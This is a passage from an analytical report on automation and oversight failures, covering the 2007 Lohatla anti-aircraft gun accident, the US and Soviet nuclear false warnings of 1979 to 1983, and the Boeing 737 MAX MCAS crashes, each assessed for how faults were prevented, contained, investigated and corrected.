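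The main rival explanation came from Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran the defence company C2I2. Within days of the accident, he told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he could not believe the cause was purely mechanical. His company had worked on two upgrade programmes for the air-defence artillery in the mid-1990s. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. Testers had set up steel poles and a rope to keep it from swinging, and the gun knocked the poles down.

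The rest of his case was second-hand or inferred. He had heard that Oerlikon warned that the Mark V was not designed for fully automatic control, and that the guns were automated anyway, without Oerlikon's help because of the arms embargo on South Africa. He suspected that Armscor, the state arms-buying agency, had rushed the upgrades by funding them one year at a time. He said it "would not surprise" him if the people who tested the upgraded guns had taken major shortcuts. His company's role gave him knowledge of the programmes and perhaps an interest in who was blamed.

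The board's finding has better support than Young's hypothesis. Anyone with access to the guns could check for sheared pins, which the hypothesis would not have predicted. The foreign failure is even stronger evidence, because a gun in another country presumably lacked South Africa's modifications. Engelbrecht reports that the police also found a mechanical error and ruled out software, but it is unclear how much they relied on the same engineers.

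The usual argument against Young is that software was not aiming the guns because they were on manual, but this does not rule out a faulty command from the drive electronics turning gun 124. The part that broke belonged to the mechanism for choosing between hand and motor drive, and its failure could have left the gun under motor power when its crew had set it to manual. There is no public evidence that this happened, and the board's explanation does not need it.

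After the board reported, Young made a different and better objection. He told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence, because his information suggested that the gun lacked end-stops. These are physical blocks that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc and, by his account, also cut its electrical and hydraulic power. The objection applies whether a pin, a motor or a program started the swing. Lekota's description supports it, since a gun that turned far enough to fire along the line cannot have met a working stop. The board and the police nevertheless concluded that human negligence was not to blame.

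### How the gun became a robot

The day after the accident, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, described a "rogue gun" that swung through a full circle and fired hundreds of shells while an officer tried in vain to shut it down. They attributed this to a "computer gremlin" that had taken over. Almost none of this agrees with what Lekota told Parliament three days later. The article also quoted an army spokesman who assumed the problem was mechanical.

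The story changed again as technology sites abroad picked it up. ITWeb had relayed Young's claim that the guns had been automated at some point. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) turned this into a claim that the gun was under fully automatic control when it killed the soldiers. Lekota had said the opposite two days earlier. TIME Techland, following a report in Wired, wrote of "robotic cannons" that could find targets and reload themselves. The Mark V did have these abilities, but that does not show what gun 124 was doing that morning.

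Corrections appeared early. The headline of The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility of a software glitch, but the article also reported the manual setting. On the same day, Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reported the view of Jim O'Halloran, a specialist at the defence publisher Jane's, that this was "not a robot gone out of control". He suspected that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and spun the turret. That explanation is mechanical, but it is not what the board found. Four days later, the headline of Democracy Now!'s *Robotic Gun Kills Nine South African Soldiers* (2007) still described the gun as robotic.

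The board's finding is still less well known than the first account of the accident. Fifteen years after Lekota announced the finding, *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023), an essay for The Atlantic, listed Lohatla as the work of a "robotic" cannon with a "possible software failure". The essay used the accident to argue for stricter regulation of robots. Its argument does not depend on this one example, but a reader who counts cases from such essays will count this one wrongly, or at least with far too much confidence.

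### Whether the case belongs in the record

If recoil swung a gun with a broken pin and no end-stop, this was not an automation accident, because it could have happened without any automation. The computerised boundaries of electric mode might have prevented the deaths if they had been in use. If the motor turned the gun against the crew's setting, the event was closer to an automation accident, but a motor running because a lever has broken is still a mechanical failure. It would clearly be an automation accident only if the gun's control system gave a wrong command.

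Nearly everything known about the cause comes from the armed forces, which owned the gun. That does not justify dismissing their finding, but not all of it can be accepted on their word. The conclusions that suited them need outside support. They blamed an unnamed foreign company and cleared everyone on the range of negligence, and a mechanical cause also spared Armscor questions about a rushed upgrade. The conclusion about negligence has little support beyond the police's agreement. The armed forces had no obvious reason to invent the broken pins in ten of their own guns, since the discovery was embarrassing and meant taking the weapons out of use.

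On this evidence, a mechanical failure is much more likely than a software fault, so the accident should be left out of any count of automation accidents unless new evidence shows that the control system moved the gun. Leaving it out weakens the comparison with civilian industry, because the McCain collision is then the only fatal military case on the list in which no enemy was attacking.

### The four questions

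The case is still evidence of how well an armed force supervised a dangerous machine. Nobody corrected the fault before the guns entered service or in the 16 years afterward. If the manufacturer knew about the earlier failure, a notice to other owners could have exposed the sheared pins at very little cost. If Young's memory is right, testers had also seen a gun swing out of control a decade earlier, though perhaps for another reason.

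The clamp did not hold, and no end-stop caught the gun. The safety officer and the crews could do nothing in two seconds. The battery had also placed its guns in a straight line for instruction, so a gun that turned sideways pointed at everyone else in the line.

Investigators probably found the part that broke, but they have not publicly explained the whole accident. Lekota promised Parliament that the results would be made public, and a press briefing followed. The public record does not appear to include the board's full report, the details of the repair, the state of the clamp and end-stops, or the name of the country where the earlier pin failed. The police sent their file to the provincial prosecutor, who was expected to order a public inquest, but there appears to be no public record of an inquest finding or of action against the manufacturer.

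To prevent a repeat, the armed forces suspended all firing of 35 mm anti-aircraft guns while the board worked, according to a ministerial reply on People's Assembly, a website that tracks South Africa's Parliament. The board then recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before any further use in training, redesigning them for safer handling, and running new operational tests before the army accepted them again. Army Technology later reported orders for spares and support from Intertechnic, Oerlikon's local agent, and Engineering News' *SA air defence artillery to be upgraded by German group* reported that Rheinmetall, which had absorbed Oerlikon, won a contract to modernise the artillery. Neither report shows whether the army carried out the redesign or the new tests. No similar accident with these guns seems to have come to light since, but that is weak evidence that the guns are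 safer without knowing how often the army has fired them.

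## False warnings of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983

The false warnings of nuclear attack raise none of the doubts that the gun at Lohatla does, because each time a computer reported missiles that did not exist. Nobody died, so these cases can show how people and safeguards stop an error in progress, which the fatal accidents cannot.

### From a signal to an assessment

The American early-warning system used satellites to detect the infrared glow of a rocket engine, then ground radars to detect the missile itself. Heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, so something that causes a false detection in one kind of sensor will seldom cause one in the other. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine can take much less.

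Computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the signals. They sent the result to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. These three posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so a duty officer could compare NORAD's analysis with some of the sensor data.

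People made every decision from there. Duty officers at the four posts first held a "missile display conference" by telephone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers and started measures to protect the forces. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever convened one, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators who investigated the 1980 alarms (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The senators counted 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, so officers were assessing a possible attack more than once a week, though none was real.

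Few of these scares went further, but one did on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House aide, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The radar had detected a real object, whereas the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 originated inside the computers.

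### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters. The emergency command post, an aircraft from which the president could direct a nuclear war, took off without the president.

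The satellites and radars had detected nothing, which exposed the error. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. Newspapers at the time reported that the alarm lasted about six minutes, but neither the Senate report nor the GAO gives its length.

NORAD was using its main warning computers, the 427M system, to test software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. Four months later NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. The press blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, an explanation that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion.

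People at NORAD had foreseen the general danger that led to the alarm. They had asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get one for lack of funds. Ding treats the alarm as a coincidence that hardly anyone could have predicted, which may be true of the exact path the data took.

### May and June 1980: a chip that wrote 2s

NORAD constantly sent the other posts a filler message to show that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the machine that composed these messages apparently began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and showed no missiles, and nobody at NORAD could see what the other posts were receiving.

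On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the Maryland centre's screen showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. The fault returned early on 3 June. The timeline below follows *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), which reconstructs the events from declassified papers that disagree on some details.

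| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 4 | With the screen clear again, crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
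| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers at all the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed no launches, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed from post to post. At one point the display reported 220 missiles that had already landed.

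The Pentagon's duty officer called a more serious conference ten minutes after the first one, which is odd because nobody believed an attack was under way. Hart and Goldwater say its purpose was to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, and he is probably right, because the second conference set off measures of its own, including the takeoff of an aircraft over the Pacific.

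On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as three days earlier to try to reproduce the fault, and it succeeded. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles. Two minutes later SAC again sent its crews to start engines, although everyone knew by then that the system was producing false warnings. NORAD reported that there was no threat after three and a half minutes, and the display conference ended half a minute later. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false display.

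The best-known story about these alarms is good evidence that a warning nearly reached the president, but it is unclear which warning it was. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, and Gates's mention of exercise tapes supports that. Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980, when the alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The figure of 2,200 also looks more like an error caused by the faulty chip.

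### Why the 1979 repairs did not prevent the 1980 alarms

After the false warning of November 1979, NORAD tried to keep test data out of the live system. The main fix was a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which cost 16 million dollars according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In March 1980, less than eleven weeks before the first false display of that year, Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat.

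The new centre began operating on 29 September 1980, but an earlier opening would not have prevented the alarm of 3 June. In 1979 false data had entered the warning computers, whereas in 1980 those computers worked properly and the equipment that composed the outgoing messages introduced the error. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the difference to Carter on 7 June in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and added that the new incidents further weakened his confidence in the system.

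A broader fix, requiring SAC to compare warnings with sensor data before starting bomber engines, would have limited the response to both faults, because each time the command posts received an attack warning while the sensors showed nothing. SAC got such a rule only after the June alarms.

The alarm of 6 June had a different fault from the one in 1979, but the circumstances were similar. NORAD was again experimenting on the computers it used to warn of attacks on North America, because it had no others to use. It had installed a software trap to catch the false numbers, but the trap did not immediately detect them. The command posts had also opened a permanent telephone link so that they could quickly override a false display. Despite both measures, SAC called out its crews.

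After the false warnings of June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. It changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, added software to check that outgoing messages matched the original data, and installed a screen that showed what the other posts were receiving. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD briefing paper (Budura, 1980), procedure also changed so that SAC would not raise its readiness until either NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it. The procedural change matters most because it limits the harm from faults nobody has foreseen.

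### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty that night at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that controlled the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), which draws on a 1999 interview with Petrov. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds reached a satellite at an angle that caused the software to classify it as rocket exhaust. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

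Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so five made no sense to him. He did not trust the new system, and neither the operators watching the satellite images nor the ground radars had confirmed a launch. The lack of radar confirmation can hardly have counted for much if he called two minutes after the alarm, as he told the Russian news agency TASS, because ordinary radars on Soviet soil could not yet have seen missiles launched from the United States. His decision must have rested mainly on the small number of missiles and his distrust of the computer.

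Almost everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defences, first made the story public in 1993. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian article, points out that Petrov's versions differ. In some he said he was forbidden to use the monitor operators' reports, while in others he said their failure to see a launch helped him decide. He also gave several reasons for his discharge from the army. The article is openly partisan and dismisses his fame as propaganda, but the inconsistencies are a fair reason to doubt the details. The alarm itself is not in doubt, because Votintsev and another retired general, Vasily Lata, also described it.

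Petrov could not have launched anything. The computer automatically sent its alarm up the chain of command, and Petrov told his superiors how to interpret it. The chain ran from him to the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff. The early-warning centre was supposed to check satellite reports against other sensors. Lata says that Oko was still in trial operation and was not yet used in decisions about retaliation, but that fits poorly with the alarm going automatically to senior commanders.

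Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union would have launched missiles if all these people had believed the warning. Podvig, who has studied the Soviet system closely, argues that its forces were built to absorb an attack and then retaliate. He thinks the leadership might have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces, but nobody would have launched a missile before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that leaders with a few minutes to decide would have retaliated. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared a Western first strike that year, to varying degrees. That fear would have made a false warning more believable, but it would not have enabled the Soviet Union to launch at once if its forces were not organized to do so. Podvig's account therefore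 seems stronger, and the popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably an exaggeration.

### Skill or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the "total system worked properly", because people recognized that the data were false and prevented any irrevocable step. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy still uses their report to argue that the alarms never brought the country near war. In *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, Kimball (2019) calls the 1979 alarm one of the most dangerous of the nuclear age. These writers disagree about how easily the alarms could have led to a missile launch.

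One piece of luck was that the false data in 1980 and 1983 looked implausible. The faulty chip produced random numbers, and Oko reported an absurdly small attack. Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would be larger would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed the sort of attack that officers had trained to expect. The operators then had to rely on the sensors, which were enough to expose the false alarm. The 1979 case is the best evidence for the view that redundancy worked.

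It also helped that the American alarms did not come during an acute crisis, although relations between the superpowers were already tense. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a false alarm could have been more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A missile test was unlikely to coincide with an alarm. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, put Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year. If they were spread evenly over time, the chance of one during a 33-minute alarm was about one in 300. A crisis is a greater worry because it lasts for days or weeks, makes an attack more plausible, and leads both sides to put their forces on alert.

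SAC's response is harder to judge. Hart and Goldwater called it prudent to start the bombers' engines, because aircraft on the ground had only minutes to escape and the crews could stop at any time. But Soviet officers might have noticed the preparations and responded with an alert of their own. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction, an American defence official could only say he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already written to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

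The American false alarms ended safely more because of design than luck. Officers could check direct sensor feeds, which gave them good reason to disbelieve the computer, and they did. However, Podvig is right that having people involved guaranteed little, since they also followed checklists that sent crews to their bombers on data they thought were false. The Soviet case is less certain. Petrov judged correctly, but it is unclear how much depended on him, and his main argument would not have applied to a false alarm that showed hundreds of missiles.

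### The four questions

Nobody corrected the faults before the systems went into use. The Air Force accepted the 427M system in September 1979, two months before the first false alarm, although the GAO had reported serious deficiencies. The GAO had complained mainly about weak management and computers with too little capacity, and it did not blame these for the false alarms. The refused test computer is the better example of a missed warning. Oko's Soviet designers had evidently not programmed its software to reject reflected sunlight.

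During the events, officers prevented any irreversible step in all three years, though not the American alert measures.

Investigators only partly explained the false warnings. They could not reproduce the November 1979 failure, and a chip that writes 2s does not explain the false report of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or the display of six missiles at the Pentagon on 6 June. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again. No Soviet investigation report appears to have become public, so the sunlight explanation for the 1983 warning rests on later accounts.

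NORAD corrected the specific faults, but in 1985 the GAO told Congress that false events had "not stopped". The GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of the warning system's modernization was working after almost eight years of development. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. If so, the United States had become better at containing false warnings than at preventing them. Soviet engineers reportedly added a cross-check with a satellite in a different orbit, but there is little public evidence of how well it worked.

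Outsiders still cannot fully check the American repairs. By 2012 the Department of Defense had released *False Missile Alerts* (1980), its 14 June progress report on the repairs, but with passages removed. The copy that an appeals panel declassified in January 2025 still omits the passage on what each command should do when a missile warning appears.

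## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software moved the aircraft based on the reading of a single sensor and left the pilots only seconds to understand why. Officers in the American false alarms, by contrast, could compare the computer's warning with the sensors before anything irreversible happened.

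### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320 and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had first certified in 1967. The 737 sits low, and the previous generation's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher. The fullest account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it in a prosecutorial tone, but it relies largely on internal Boeing and FAA documents.

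When the aircraft neared a stall, the new engines tended to push its nose up further. An aircraft stalls when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, grows too large and the wing loses lift. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots felt the control column slacken, although the rules required smooth resistance. Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

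MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle pushes the nose up or down. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States and took part in both foreign inquiries, described the system's logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. It then moved the stabilizer to lower the nose, and returned it once the angle had fallen. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Two "cutout" switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor, after which the crew had to adjust the stabilizer by hand.

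Every 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose reduces the reading and MCAS stops. A broken sensor may keep reading high whatever the aircraft does, so MCAS would repeat its nose-down command for as long as the pilots kept correcting it.

### More authority, same rating

Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds. In March 2016 it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. The maximum movement in one activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5 degrees.

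Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unintended activation as "major", the second lowest of four hazard classes, which determine how much protection the design must include. After the change in 2016, Boeing's pilots repeated their evaluation in a simulator and kept the rating.

The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it at once. FAA guidance allowed about four seconds for this. Boeing's engineers had tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but they had not simulated the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing's test pilots therefore faced only one of the several problems that an airline crew would have at once. The NTSB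 concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect a crew's response.

Boeing also had a warning from a simulator test in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this result in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but could find no record of having told the FAA. One slow response does not show that most pilots would fail, and Boeing noted that a typical response took about four seconds. But if the pilot is the only backup, slow responses matter more than typical ones. Boeing also made MCAS stronger after this test.

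Several employees asked about the hazards of MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect it. In June 2016 another asked what a faulty reading would do, and a colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That same month, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated activations, an engineer asked if this was a safety issue. His colleague did not think so, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and end up with the stabilizer far out of position. The project's chief engineer told the committee's staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

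Airline pilots knew even less about MCAS. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the stronger version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. An FAA official who had not heard of the redesign agreed. The House Committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about the redesign. Boeing wanted airlines to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and in 2013 its employees had worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing did tell the FAA that MCAS existed, but an international review found that the details had reached disconnected groups at the agency, which had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing's staff.

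### Three flights with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, the day before the first crash, the same Lion Air aircraft flew with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker ran from take-off to landing. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds and the crew raised it again. This cycle repeated several times until they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched the stabilizer motor off. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again and left it off. The crew flew to their destination, adjusting the stabilizer by hand.

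After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account of his report includes neither the stick shaker nor the repeated nose-down movements. Indonesia's accident investigators (KNKT) found that the crew's entry in the defect record was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault, according to the summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). The next crew took over the aircraft without knowing the remedy that had worked for this crew, much as the new watch on the Gettysburg did not know about the faulty IFF.

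Flight 610 began the same way the next morning. The crew countered the first two nose-down movements and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, but this was not in the pilots' manuals, and they retracted the flaps again. Over the next six minutes MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement, though only partly for the last few, and never used the cutout switches.

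On Ethiopian 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, about 59 degrees above the right. MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain corrected only part of the movement. He fully countered the second activation but did not correct the rest of the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them. MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer, which was still in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level.

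About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up movements by the electric motor, so someone had probably switched it back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft began its final dive.

### The months between the crashes

Oversight after the first crash is easier to judge than oversight before it, because by then Boeing and the FAA knew which fault to look for.

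| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 crashes |
| 6 November | Boeing sends airlines a bulletin on faulty angle-of-attack readings |
| 7 November | The FAA issues an emergency directive with similar instructions |
| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines |
| 27 November | Boeing tells the pilots' union at American Airlines that a software fix may take about six weeks |
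| 3 December | The FAA completes its estimate of the risk of further crashes |
| January 2019 | The FAA starts its first detailed review of MCAS |
| 10 March | Ethiopian 302 crashes |
| 11 March | China grounds the 737 MAX |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds it |

Boeing's bulletin was far more specific than the Army's message to Patriot users before Dhahran. It warned that the stabilizer could lower the nose for up to ten seconds at a time and start again five seconds after a pilot stopped it, and it told crews to use the cutout switches. The House Committee criticizes Boeing for not warning pilots that several alerts could occur at once. This is a little unfair, since the bulletin listed nine possible indications and said that "some or all" might occur.

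But neither the bulletin nor the FAA's directive mentioned MCAS. The FAA had included it in a draft and then removed it. Stephen Dickson, who later headed the agency, explained that a term that wasn't in the manuals might confuse pilots in an emergency. Pilots read directives on the ground, however, when they have time to learn why the aircraft might behave strangely, even if they need an instruction more than an explanation when they have seconds to act. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, objected that MCAS did not look like the ordinary stabilizer failure in the procedure, so pilots would be slower to diagnose it. She also faulted the FAA for not requiring training. In January, Boeing proposed that pilots should only have to read about MCAS.

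In its risk estimate, the FAA assumed that 1 per cent of crews would fail to carry out the directive successfully, FlightGlobal reported when the House committee released the estimate in December 2019. On that assumption, and with no change to the software, the agency expected about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft (15.4 over about 45 years, according to the Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019).

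If the FAA simply multiplied the number of sensor faults by the share of crews that would fail to handle them, its estimate of 15.4 crashes implies about 1,540 faults, with one crew in 100 failing. If one crew in ten failed, the same number of faults would cause 154 crashes. The estimate depended heavily on how well pilots would respond, and the first crash had already cast doubt on Boeing's assumption about their response.

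Even so, the FAA's figures implied that another crash that winter was very unlikely. If 400 aircraft were in service, roughly the number flying by March 2019, and each would fly for 25 years, the chance of a crash in the 97 days between the estimate and the Ethiopian accident was about 1.4 per cent. A far too optimistic assumption is a better explanation for the accident than chance. The Ethiopian pilots are the only ones publicly known to have faced this fault after the directive, and they failed to recover.

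The FAA and Boeing gave similar reasons for letting the aircraft fly. Dickson said the estimate was meant to determine how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing told FlightGlobal that an FAA review board had considered the directive and the bulletin sufficient until new software was ready, and that its own risk analysis agreed with the FAA's. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the House committee's staff that what the agency had learned after the first crash did not seriously concern him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA had "rolled the dice", as quoted in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

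Regulators can hardly ground a fleet for every defect, so allowing an aircraft to fly under temporary instructions is not reckless in itself. But these instructions relied on the same pilot response that had failed on Lion Air 610. After the second crash, the FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that "fact-based, data-driven decision making" had guided its response. Yet the most important figure in December 2018 was an assumption, and the crews' record by then, one recovery and one crash, gave little support for it.

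### The grounding and the redesign

China's regulator was the first to ground the 737 MAX, the day after the second crash, and others soon followed. The FAA had certified the aircraft and presumably knew the most about it, but it was the last civil aviation authority to act, according to the House committee. The FAA completed a new risk analysis on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day. The other regulators' independence was a useful safeguard that had no close equivalent in the military cases, since no outside authority could order the US Army to switch off its Patriots.

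The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, and some countries waited longer. Boeing took two years to finish a fix it had hoped to complete in six weeks.

In its response to the Indonesian final report, Boeing described the main changes to MCAS. The system now activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. Boeing also promised new manuals and training. These changes directly address the faults in the original design, and there seem to have been no crashes involving MCAS since.

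In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA that went beyond MCAS. It wanted manufacturers to examine how every alert that might accompany a failure would affect the crew, on the MAX and on all other US-certified airliners. It also asked for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that help a crew see which problem to deal with first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that existing methods of assessing human error were unsatisfactory.

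### What the investigators disagreed about

The Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the investigators' report.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) attributed the crash mainly to MCAS. Its statement of probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, cites repeated nose-down commands after a false sensor reading and calls the activation "unrecoverable". American investigators thought the bureau had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. When the bureau left their comments out of the final report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. A month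 later, the NTSB (2023) disputed several more findings. French investigators also questioned the report, according to Key.Aero's *Ethiopian 737 MAX crash report criticised*.

Both main parties had an interest in the answer. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and the Ethiopian bureau is part of its transport ministry. The NTSB represented the United States, where the aircraft was built and certified. The French criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interested, because Boeing's main rival is based in France.

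"Unrecoverable" is probably too strong a word for the whole Ethiopian flight. The Lion Air crew of 28 October had recovered from the same kind of fault, and the Ethiopian pilots could have raised the nose fully with the electric switches before disconnecting the motor. The word may well be accurate for the last half-minute. But even if the crew made serious mistakes, the design was still at fault, because Boeing had relied on two people facing several alarms at once as the only protection against one broken sensor. The NTSB's 2022 criticism is therefore compatible with its 2019 findings, which it had said did not analyse the pilots' actions.

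### The four questions

Nobody stopped the fault before the aircraft entered service, although people inside Boeing had asked about both the single sensor and the repeated activations.

One of the three crews brought the aircraft under control. An automatic comparison of the two sensors would have exposed the fault on all three flights. The MAX was supposed to have a standard alert for such a disagreement, but a software error had disabled it on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and told the FAA and airlines only after the first crash.

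Investigators found the technical cause quickly. Eight days after Lion Air 610 crashed, a Boeing bulletin described the faulty reading and the repeated nose-down movements. The final Indonesian report took a year and the Ethiopian one almost four, but it was clear that MCAS was dangerous before either was published.

A second 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the first, before Boeing had finished a software patch. The Army had a finished patch before the Dhahran attack but did not deliver it in time. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft until Boeing's patch was ready, so the decision to keep flying is harder to defend than the Army's delay.

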